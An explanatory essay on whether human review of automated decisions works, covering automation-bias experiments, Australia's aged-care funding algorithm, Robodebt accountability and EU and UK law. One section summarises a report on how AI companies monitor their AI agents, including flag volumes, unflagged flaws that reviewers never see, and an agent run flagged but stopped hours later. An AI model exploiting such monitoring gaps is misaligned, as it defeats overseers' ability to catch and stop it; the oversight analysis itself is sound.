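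An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Letting officials override the system helps only if they use that discretion well, and in several US jurisdictions judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and jailed them instead. Rules that require meaningful review usually call for reviewers to understand how the system reached its answer, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust incorrect recommendations more.

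He also argues that such rules make faulty tools look safe, so agencies adopt tools they should have rejected, then blame their staff when something goes wrong. Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, and their chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. At that rate, detectives would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches to avoid pursuing the wrong person.

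Courts can make the same mistake. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

His most general objection is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a program is right in 97 per cent of yes-or-no decisions and a reviewer in 92 per cent, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 cases, they disagree in two situations:

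| | Cases |
|---|---|
| The program is wrong and the reviewer is right | 276 |
| The program is right and the reviewer is wrong | 776 |

When the reviewer and the program disagree, the program is right about three times in four. If the reviewer's answer is always used, accuracy falls from 97 to 92 per cent. To improve on the program, the reviewer has to know which disagreements to act on, for example by overriding it only when she has a document that it never received.

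Green would therefore make agencies prove that review works before they rely on it. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to publish a written case for the algorithm, including evidence that people can oversee it, and get approval from the public or an elected body. The evidence would come from laboratory tests, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the algorithm. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff responded to the algorithm.

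Under his scheme, an algorithm could decide mostly alone if it had proved trustworthy and the decision needed little discretion. People would decide alone if the algorithm was untrustworthy and the decision needed much discretion. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if tests showed it improved their decisions.

The proposal would slow adoption, which is a drawback when people are waiting months for a benefit. But a laboratory test with a few hundred old cases takes far less work than reopening thousands of decisions. Green also objects that even perfect review would lend legitimacy to uses he considers unjust, such as surveillance. Testing cannot answer that objection, because it shows whether an agency's staff can catch errors, not whether the agency should be using the system at all.

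### Experiments with wrong advice

In laboratory experiments published in 2019, Green and Yiling Chen studied how people use risk scores to make predictions. According to Green's later account, algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people usually misjudge when to depart from it. Green and Chen also found racial bias in how people used the scores. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion could help.

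Reviewers may also fail to step in where it matters most. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. A count of corrections would not show this. Suppose a program makes ten errors of £10 and ten of £500, and a reviewer corrects eight of the small errors and two of the large ones. She has corrected half of the errors but only 21 per cent of their total value.

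*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested whether future army officers follow wrong advice as often as other people do. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

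The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the recommendation against a guide:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Failed to switch to correct advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

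The figures of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are shares of rounds, not people, and they understate how often participants followed wrong advice because the advice was right in many of those rounds. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18 per cent of the time and cadets about 8 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

The experiment cannot show whether the cadets' advantage comes from their training. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The public also did barely better than guessing in the practice rounds, and people who can't do a task will struggle to notice bad advice about it. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but each score is based on only five rounds.

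Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take good advice. They say they analysed only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But their analysis includes 1,592 easy rounds with AI advice, and the 702 members of the public should have had about 1,560 in total. The 45 per cent may therefore include many people who were right at first and had no reason to switch.

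Across all rounds, the cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told that their adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The public changed theirs equally often in both cases.

### A field experiment in college admissions

Experienced officials doing their normal work may be harder to sway. Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two machine-learning models on slightly different years of past data to predict whether an applicant would be admitted. Both models scored applicants from 1 to 10. They were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

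Among applicants whose two scores differed, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21). Larger differences between the scores did not have a consistent effect either. If officers had simply followed the scores, applicants who happened to get the higher one would have had a clear advantage.

The experiment is reassuring because it rules out officers simply copying the score, but it cannot rule out a modest influence. The estimate's standard error was 0.33 percentage points, so the data are compatible with an advantage of up to about 1.1 points. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so an extra point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

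It also could not show whether officers made good decisions, because there is no agreed correct answer about whom to admit. An officer who ignores every score avoids being misled by bad ones but also loses the benefit of good ones.

### Why the results conflict

One explanation is that reviewers differ in what they know. Hotline workers in Allegheny County and admissions officers could use information that the algorithm did not have, while participants in the aircraft experiment had only a picture and a guide. A 2024 meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, supports this explanation. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate.

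How often a system fails also affects how well people catch its errors. The advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong about half the time, whereas an official may see a program give hundreds of correct answers before a wrong one. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies, so the cadets might have been less alert with a better system.

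Reviewers may miss more errors as they get used to relying on an AI system. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on assistants designed to save time by giving direct answers. People came to rely on these assistants more, and were less able to detect even obvious errors when the assistants later gave incorrect guidance. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If it is large, an agency that tests its reviewers in their first week will overestimate how well they catch errors later.

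A judge who departs from an algorithm's recommendation might be correcting an error or adding a prejudice. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In Virginia, judges gave young defendants lighter sentences than their high risk scores suggested. Many people would approve only of the Virginia decisions, because a judge may reasonably think that youth calls for leniency even if it raises the risk of another crime.

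### Ten thousand decisions a day

If a program makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes five minutes to check, even good reviewers need about 833 hours a day between them to check them all. If each reviewer can spend six hours a day reading cases, the office needs 139 reviewers.

Suppose an office has 10,000 cases and 20 reviewers with 120 hours between them. It can spend 43 seconds on every case, which may not be enough to open the documents, or spend five minutes on each of 1,440 cases and leave 8,560 unread. The first option lets the office claim that a person reviews every decision, but the second will probably catch more mistakes. The second works best if the office can identify doubtful cases, since the formula for when review is worthwhile shows a greater benefit from checking those.

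When people review the cases a program flags as doubtful, a fault that raises the number of flags can leave them furthest behind when the program most needs checking. Suppose the program flags 1,000 cases a day and the office has 14 reviewers, just enough to check them. If a fault raises the number of flags to 3,000 a day, the backlog grows by about 2,000 a day. After ten working days, the office would need 20 days to clear the backlog, even if no new flags arrived.

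*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, examines how such companies supervise the AI agents that do their research and engineering. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged records first, so most of the 100,000 are not awaiting human review. But staff see only what the filter passes on, and Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated its summarising and human review steps.

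If a single incident produced 5,000 flags for people to read, clearing them at 50 a week would take nearly two years. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could review flags faster in an emergency, but doubt that it could review them fast enough in a severe one.

### The aged-care tool that assessors could not overrule

In November 2025 Australia began using the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much publicly funded help older people receive at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, and an algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and being placed one level too low can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. Experts helped set the levels by estimating from people's answers how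 much support they would need. There is no public evidence that anyone then checked whether people with those answers did well on the support they received.

The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, defended the system in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), saying that a human always carries out the assessment and that the automated part only applies rules that must be the same for everyone. An official called a delegate then signs off on the result.

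But the delegate has little to decide. An internal summary in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) shows that delegates must set funding levels by prescribed methods. The assessor cannot change the level either. According to Aged Care Guide, early guidance had promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before launch. People took part before and after the algorithm ran, but nobody had the power to correct its result at the time, so this was not human review in the sense used here.

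Rae has a point about equal treatment. If every assessor could change the level at will, two people with the same needs might get different amounts, and Kentucky's bail hearings show that overrides can be unfair. But an agency can count the overrides and require a written reason for each. If 50 assessors independently raised the level for people with dementia who live alone, the department would have strong evidence of a systematic error within weeks.

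Without an override, people had to ask for an internal review after receiving their result. The number of requests grew quickly:

| Date | Requests since 1 November 2025 | Finished | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | 414 | 2 | Not known |
| About March 2026 | About 800 | 181 | 24 |
| Early June 2026 | 989 | 606 | 132 |

The January figures come from *Aged care assessment failures escalate as review requests surge*, a release by The Nationals, an opposition party. The next figures come from evidence to a parliamentary committee, reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Aged Care Guide reports the June figures, and also reports that there were only 170 requests in all of 2024–25 under the old system.

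Reviewers upheld the original decision in 92 of the 606 finished requests and changed it in 132. People withdrew 215 requests, the department ruled that 102 had no legal standing, and the published breakdown does not account for the other 65. Reviewers with the power to change the result therefore found a reason to do so in 59 per cent of the 224 requests in which they upheld or changed the decision. As with appeals against health insurers, this percentage does not measure how often the algorithm is wrong.

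Warnings came early. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, told Parliament on 9 February 2026 that experienced clinicians could not override the algorithm (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). On 1 April, a society of specialists in the care of older people wrote to ministers that the system was failing to identify key risks (The Medical Republic, *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*). A department official told senators that assessors' most common complaint was being unable to change the outcome.

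The Commonwealth Ombudsman first investigated complaints about the tool, but not the tool itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). His finished report criticized the tool as well. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness, and that the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it created. He made ten recommendations, including changing the law to let assessors override the algorithm.

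He also criticised the department for not enforcing its contractors' quality-control duties or checking that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Омбудсман Австралії назвав алгоритм оцінки догляду за літніми несправедливим*, which relays a report in The Guardian. An override would do little good if the person using it were not qualified to judge.

A Senate committee has also called for an immediate change in the law to permit overrides, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government said it would consider the Ombudsman's report, and an independent review is due in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, in July 2026, the government introduced a procedure for assessors to refer wrong results to the department, but the Ombudsman doubted that this was enough.

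The department also decided to let assessors reopen and amend completed assessments. Experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called this a workaround. Editing helps if the assessor entered something incorrectly. But if the answers are right and the algorithm is wrong, an assessor can raise the level only by changing a true answer to a false one. Anyone who later studied the records would find that the algorithm had given the right level for the answers entered.

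### How to test a reviewer

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally assigned but cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. They suggest measuring how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they override a recommendation or refer it to someone senior, and how many planted errors they catch.

Time per case can show that a reviewer isn't reading the files. If files take four minutes to read and an official typically approves them in 20 seconds, the approvals mean very little. A long review is weaker evidence that the official did read the file, since they may have spent the time waiting for a slow computer.

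Override rates are harder to interpret. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,000 decisions, of which 30 are wrong, and each overrides 30:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 27 | 3 |
| Right decisions made wrong | 3 | 27 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 6 | 54 |

A and B both have an override rate of 3 per cent, but A removes most of the errors, while B nearly doubles them. A manager who saw only the override rates could not tell the two apart.

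Planting errors solves this because the office knows the right answers in advance. It adds made-up cases with wrong recommendations to the normal work and counts how many the reviewers catch. It should also plant unusual cases with correct recommendations, or a reviewer who rejects anything unusual will get a perfect score. A small number of planted cases gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74 to 85 per cent.

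Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report such results for the whole chain of checks. Their measure is the share of planted flaws, such as a security hole hidden in code, that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. The monitor flags 90, and reviewers recognise 72 of those as real problems. The reviewers catch 80 per cent of the flaws they see, but 28 of the original 100 get through. Better reviewers alone could not reduce that number below ten, because they never see the ten flaws the monitor missed. The company could find those only by having people read some unflagged work too.

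Other industries already test their human reviewers with planted cases. US airport security projects images of fake weapons onto the X-ray screens staff watch, and medical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

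Tests with planted cases probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people are more careful when they suspect a test. An office can reduce this effect by planting cases rarely and making them look ordinary. Spatola recommends checking whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, so the office should repeat the test after staff have used the system for months.

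### From alarm to repair

Catching an error helps only if someone then stops it. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole delay from an AI agent's action to the automated flag, then to human review, and finally to repair.

One incident at OpenAI shows why the times taken to detect a problem, begin reviewing it and stop the run need to be measured separately. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Halving the detection time would have saved less than eight minutes, so the company had far more to gain by stopping the run sooner after the review began.

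Public agencies can lose even more time at this stage. HMRC learned that it was stopping child benefit payments to eligible families but continued the suspensions for about two weeks. In the aged-care case, assessors could identify a wrong result on the day they saw it, but correcting it required a formal review, and the department had finished only two of the first 414 reviews by late January. Reviewers who are excellent at detecting errors can still prevent very little harm if they have to wait for a committee, a contractor or a change in the law.

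A lengthening delay is also a warning that flags are arriving faster than people can deal with them, and Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments could use it as a sign to intervene. If managers reward staff for a short delay, staff can shorten it by closing flags unread, so the office should report the delay together with the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

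## Who answers for a wrong automated decision

A known fault can go unrepaired for months because nobody in the organisation has to answer for the delay. Scholars give three main explanations of how responsibility gets lost when software helps make a decision.

### How responsibility gets lost

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in a 2004 article of that name. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, because that person can control it and predict its behaviour. Matthias argued that this stops being true of machines that keep learning while in use. Suppose a lender's program retrains itself every night and begins to refuse loans to nurses who work night shifts. No programmer wrote that rule, and the staff running the program could not have foreseen it. Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the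 staff, so society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

Even when no machine is involved, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result of a government decision, because so many officials contribute to it. One drafts the policy, another checks the cost and a minister signs it, each relying on the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this in 1980 as the problem of many hands. He still wanted to judge each official by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known.

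The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned that the wrong person gets blamed when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who had not been watching the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators had also criticised its safety culture.

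In Matthias's case nobody deserves the blame, Thompson's officials each deserve some of it, and Elish's operator gets more than a fair share. Records of who knew what would help divide the blame among many hands, but they cannot identify a culprit if nobody could have foreseen the fault. To avoid a moral crumple zone, investigators have to ask what the operator could realistically have done with the time, information and authority available.

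### The reply that someone can be made liable

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that human choices, not the complexity of the technology, determine whether a responsibility gap appears. Someone decides to use a learning machine before it has learned anything, and the law can make that person or company pay for any harm it causes. Employers already pay for many of their employees' mistakes, including ones they could not have predicted.

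A Canadian tribunal applied this reasoning in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could travel first and claim the discount for bereaved travellers afterwards. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800, without having to work out why the chatbot had made the mistake.

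Liability also gives organisations a reason to use better programs. In the earlier example, a wrong decision cost 19, but the organisation bore only 1 of that and could break even with a program that was right half the time. If it had to compensate everyone in full, it would need 95 per cent accuracy to break even. If only one victim in ten won compensation, it would bear an average of 2.8 per wrong decision and break even at about 74 per cent. Liability therefore has much less effect if most victims don't know they have a claim.

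Johnson's reply works better for compensation than for blame. It can be fair to make a company pay for an accident that nobody could have prevented, but jailing one of its engineers for the accident would be unfair. Government liability has a further weakness, because taxpayers provide the money and the officials who made the decision may lose nothing.

### What happened to the Robodebt officials

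In a sealed chapter of its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into Robodebt named people for further investigation. It referred six of them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a new federal watchdog. The six included Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in April 2024 to take no action on the six people referred to it. After complaints, its inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and decided that the commission should investigate. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the commission's resulting report, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four.

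Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging, when he knew it would be central. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, misled the Ombudsman in 2017 by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of a reply to him and then telling him that it concerned a different proposal.

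The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors. It can compel witnesses to answer questions, but a criminal court cannot use those answers against them. Withnell admitted to the commission that he had always known about the averaging and had rewritten the proposal to suggest that there would be none. The commission thought that without those admissions there would be reasonable doubt about his role and state of mind.

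A separate inquiry examined whether officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, which covers carelessness as well as dishonesty. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), the Royal Commission referred only current staff to the inquiry, because only they could be punished. Ministers and heads of departments then referred former officials. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to make clear that the inquiry could investigate former heads of departments.

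The inquiry found that 12 of the 16 people referred to it had broken the code, 97 times in total. The table combines the inquiry's results with those of the anti-corruption investigation, and some people may appear in more than one row.

| People | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 current public servants | Broke the code | Reprimands, fines or demotions recommended, but one retired first |
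| 6 former public servants | Broke the code | No penalty available |
| 2 former heads of Human Services | Broke the code 25 times between them | Named publicly, but no penalty available |
| Withnell and Wilson | Serious corrupt conduct | No referral to prosecutors |
| Morrison, Campbell and two others | No corrupt conduct | None from this investigation |

For five years, former officials who broke the code must disclose the breach if asked when they apply for public service work. The Australian Public Service Commission said some of them would probably have been dismissed if they had not already left.

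The government released the sealed chapter in March 2026, the same week as the watchdog's report, and announced that all the investigations were over. In 2017, it had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) quotes her calling the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

### Which account fits

Matthias's account does not fit Robodebt. The scheme followed a fixed rule that anyone could check with a calculator, and lawyers had foreseen the legal problem before it began.

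The problem of many hands explains much more of the robodebt failure. The Royal Commission found a "chasm" between the department that made welfare policy and the one that ran the scheme, according to The Canberra Times' *'Repeated failures' of APS lashed in robodebt report*. Confusion about which was responsible helped the scheme start and continue. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found a similar chain in the events of 2015. The team that designed the scheme knew little about welfare law and did not properly involve its own department's lawyers. Social Services relied on that team's assurances, and ministers relied on Social Services.

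Morrison's case shows how much a minister's reliance on his department can excuse. According to the Royal Commission, he received a brief in February 2015 saying that averaging would require a change in the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in March said that no change was needed. The anti-corruption investigators thought he was unlikely to have noticed the inconsistency, because the budget committee had many portfolios before it and his alone had 51 proposals. They held that ministers are entitled to rely on their departments for such matters. In AAP's *Grossly disappointing*, Morrison likewise said that he had followed the departments' advice and that it had been wrong.

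That may be a fair answer to an accusation of dishonesty. But if a minister can rely on one department, which relies on another that never asked its lawyers, an unlawful scheme can get through without anyone checking whether it was lawful. The watchdog thought that independent legal advice before the cabinet decision would very likely have stopped the scheme in that form. It made no new recommendations because the government had already adopted the Royal Commission's proposals for such advice.

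There is less evidence of a moral crumple zone. The inquiries criticized senior officials most harshly, and the Australian Public Service Commission said that some front-line staff had raised concerns and been ignored. Claimants had to make up for the program's weaknesses by disproving its calculations.

The class action also gives Johnson's reply some support. It made the government refund the debts and pay compensation, although the government settled without admitting liability. The claimants sued the government as a whole, so nobody had to solve the problem of many hands first. That helped the victims, but it left personal blame to inquiries that finished more than six years after the scheme ended.

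### Decisions made by software alone

Compensation often arrives years late, so people also need ways to challenge a decision while it still matters. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right applies whether the system uses fixed rules or machine learning. It does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A government can automate benefit decisions by passing such a law.

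The word "solely" leaves a loophole, which the EU's Court of Justice narrowed in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses statistical methods to score how likely people are to repay loans. A woman whose loan application had been refused asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and said that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid explaining the score by saying that the bank had made the decision, and the bank could say that it didn't know how the score worked.

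In February 2025 the court considered what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court said she was entitled to know which of her data the credit agency had used and how. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help.

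Such an explanation can expose a bad rule. If Australians had received letters with the clear explanation "we divided your yearly income by 26", many could have seen the error at once. Such explanations are less useful against a statistical model. A woman may learn that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for longer, but she still can't tell from this whether the model is right to penalise people who move.

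### Decisions that an official signs

Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. The article gives people a right to learn about such a decision, respond to it, have a person step in and challenge the outcome. Samiul Huq's *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) points out that these rights do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI strongly influenced it.

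Adding a human reviewer can leave people with fewer rights. Suppose an agency's program wrongly refuses 300 benefit claims, and all 300 people can demand human intervention under Article 22C. If the agency then hires an official whose involvement counts as meaningful and who corrects 30 of the mistakes, the other 270 people lose their Article 22C rights. They may still be able to appeal under benefits law, but applicants for a loan or a job often have no such appeal.

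When HMRC suspended child benefit payments in 2025, it said it had not used automated decision-making, since staff stopped each payment by hand. Under the current rules, that would depend on whether those staff were meaningfully involved. The law requires an organisation to consider how far profiling produced the decision, but it sets no minimum for how long a reviewer must spend or how many documents they must check.

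Public bodies also have an older duty to make reasonable inquiries, which comes from a 1976 case in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to help, so the education secretary judged the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to drop it. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers.

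Samiul Huq argues that when an official relies heavily on an AI recommendation, the duty to inquire should cover the system as well as the facts of the case. An agency that acts on risk scores would need to know whether the system was suitable for the decision and how reliable it was. The legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested that courts may need to review such decisions more strictly. Huq thinks the existing test is enough, because the more an official relies on a system, the more important information about that system becomes to a rational decision.

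Under the existing test, courts step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough to decide. In a 2014 dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, judges refused to extend the duty to inquire to cases where further inquiries would merely have been sensible. A 2019 Court of Appeal case, *Balajigari*, is closer to automated benefit checks. The Home Office had accused migrants of dishonesty because they had reported different incomes to it and to the tax authority. The court said that a discrepancy could justify suspicion, but that officials had to give people a chance to explain before finding them dishonest.

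Neither case involved AI, so Huq's extension of them to AI remains an argument. Claimants also have to learn that a program influenced the decision, and in England they must normally go to court within three months. If they win, the agency usually has to decide again, and it may lawfully reach the same answer.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Australia's aged-care tool prevents its overseers from overriding its output, which these rules would forbid in a high-risk system. But a person who receives a wrong decision may struggle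 to use Article 14 directly, because it regulates how providers design systems and doesn't create a right to have a case reconsidered.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them. They will start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing benefit claims, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules. Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply.

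### Disputes in Australia and South Africa

After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear route to review, that independent experts be able to examine the rules behind the decisions, and that a public body audit them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) committed the Australian government to a consistent legal framework for such decisions. In March 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). Under privacy rules that start in December 2026, people will be told more about when the government uses programs in such decisions, but the rules give no one a new right to have a decision changed.

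The same concern has arisen over the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled Australians' support. A 2024 law provided for budgets based on a standard assessment of a person's needs. In December 2025 The Guardian reported plans for software to calculate the budgets from the assessors' answers. Staff would have no discretion to change the amount, and the appeals tribunal could order a new assessment but not set a different budget. If the calculation was wrong, a second assessment with the same answers would presumably produce the same wrong budget.

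A South African court has struck down the rules behind an automated system for deciding who gets a welfare grant. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost no money. From 2022, people could apply only online, and the agency automatically checked their bank accounts and government records. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that the system could treat any bank deposit as income, even a loan or money received for someone else. That fault lay in a simple rule and did not require machine learning. Applicants also had to appeal online.

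The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Some of the people who lost the grant may not have qualified for it. But the government had estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group, so the fall should have prompted an investigation.

Two campaigning organisations challenged the rules, and in January 2025 the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so the ruling did not immediately help applicants.

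The case challenged the rules themselves, so conceding one applicant's grant would not have ended it. An agency can end individual challenges by conceding them one at a time, as the Australian government did in the first Federal Court case against Robodebt.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

In the United States, the constitution generally entitles people to notice and a hearing when the government takes away their benefits. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that automation weakens both, because notices do not explain what the program did and officials at hearings tend to trust it. Programmers can also change the law by accident when they translate it into code. In Colorado, they put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, one of which denied health cover to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income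 limits that no law authorised.

She proposed that notices include a record of the rules and facts the program used, and that officials at hearings explain in detail why they relied on the program. She also proposed that agencies test their software and publish its code.

Courts may think that hiring an expert to examine a program costs too much for one small claim, but Citron argued that they should count everyone who would benefit. Suppose an expert charges $20,000 to examine a program that wrongly refused someone $1,000. If the same fault affected 5,000 people, the examination would cost $4 for each of them.

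In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), another law professor, Aziz Huq, examined possible reasons for a general right of this kind, including accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and effects on society as a whole. He found that none of them justified it. People make mistakes too, and often can't accurately explain their own decisions. A person can also take part in a machine's decision by correcting the data. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system designed and tested to meet standards of accuracy, fairness and privacy.

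Huq is right that replacing a good program with a less accurate official would not help most claimants. But his alternative is hard to enforce if nobody has the outcomes needed to test the program, as when a lender can't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model that is accurate on average also does little for someone who is refused a loan because it has the wrong address for them.

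Citron and Huq disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both want agencies to test their systems, and neither thinks an official's signature is enough. Citron's open rules are especially useful against faults in fixed rules, such as Robodebt's, while Huq's approach is better suited to learned models. With either kind of system, a hearing remains valuable for someone who knows a relevant fact the program never received.

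### Blame and the discovery of errors

The way an organisation assigns blame affects whether its officials look for errors and report them. Suppose admitting an error does an official 4 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost promotion, while getting caught hiding it does 10. If the chance of getting caught is 30 per cent, the average harm from hiding it is 3, so a selfish official will keep quiet. Doubling the punishment for hiding it raises that average to 6, which makes admission the better choice. But if ignorance is a complete excuse, the official can avoid any harm by not looking for errors at all.

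In the Robodebt case, Wilson hid the legal advice from the Ombudsman in 2017, when it might have stopped the scheme. Others did not ask for advice at all. The Royal Commission found that the scheme would probably have ended if Christian Porter, then the minister for social services, had promptly requested advice in early 2017, according to AAP's *Ministers taken to task for unlawful robodebt scheme*. Figures cited by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet put the number of reviews at about 220,000 before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, so roughly four-fifths came after the scheme's faults had become public.

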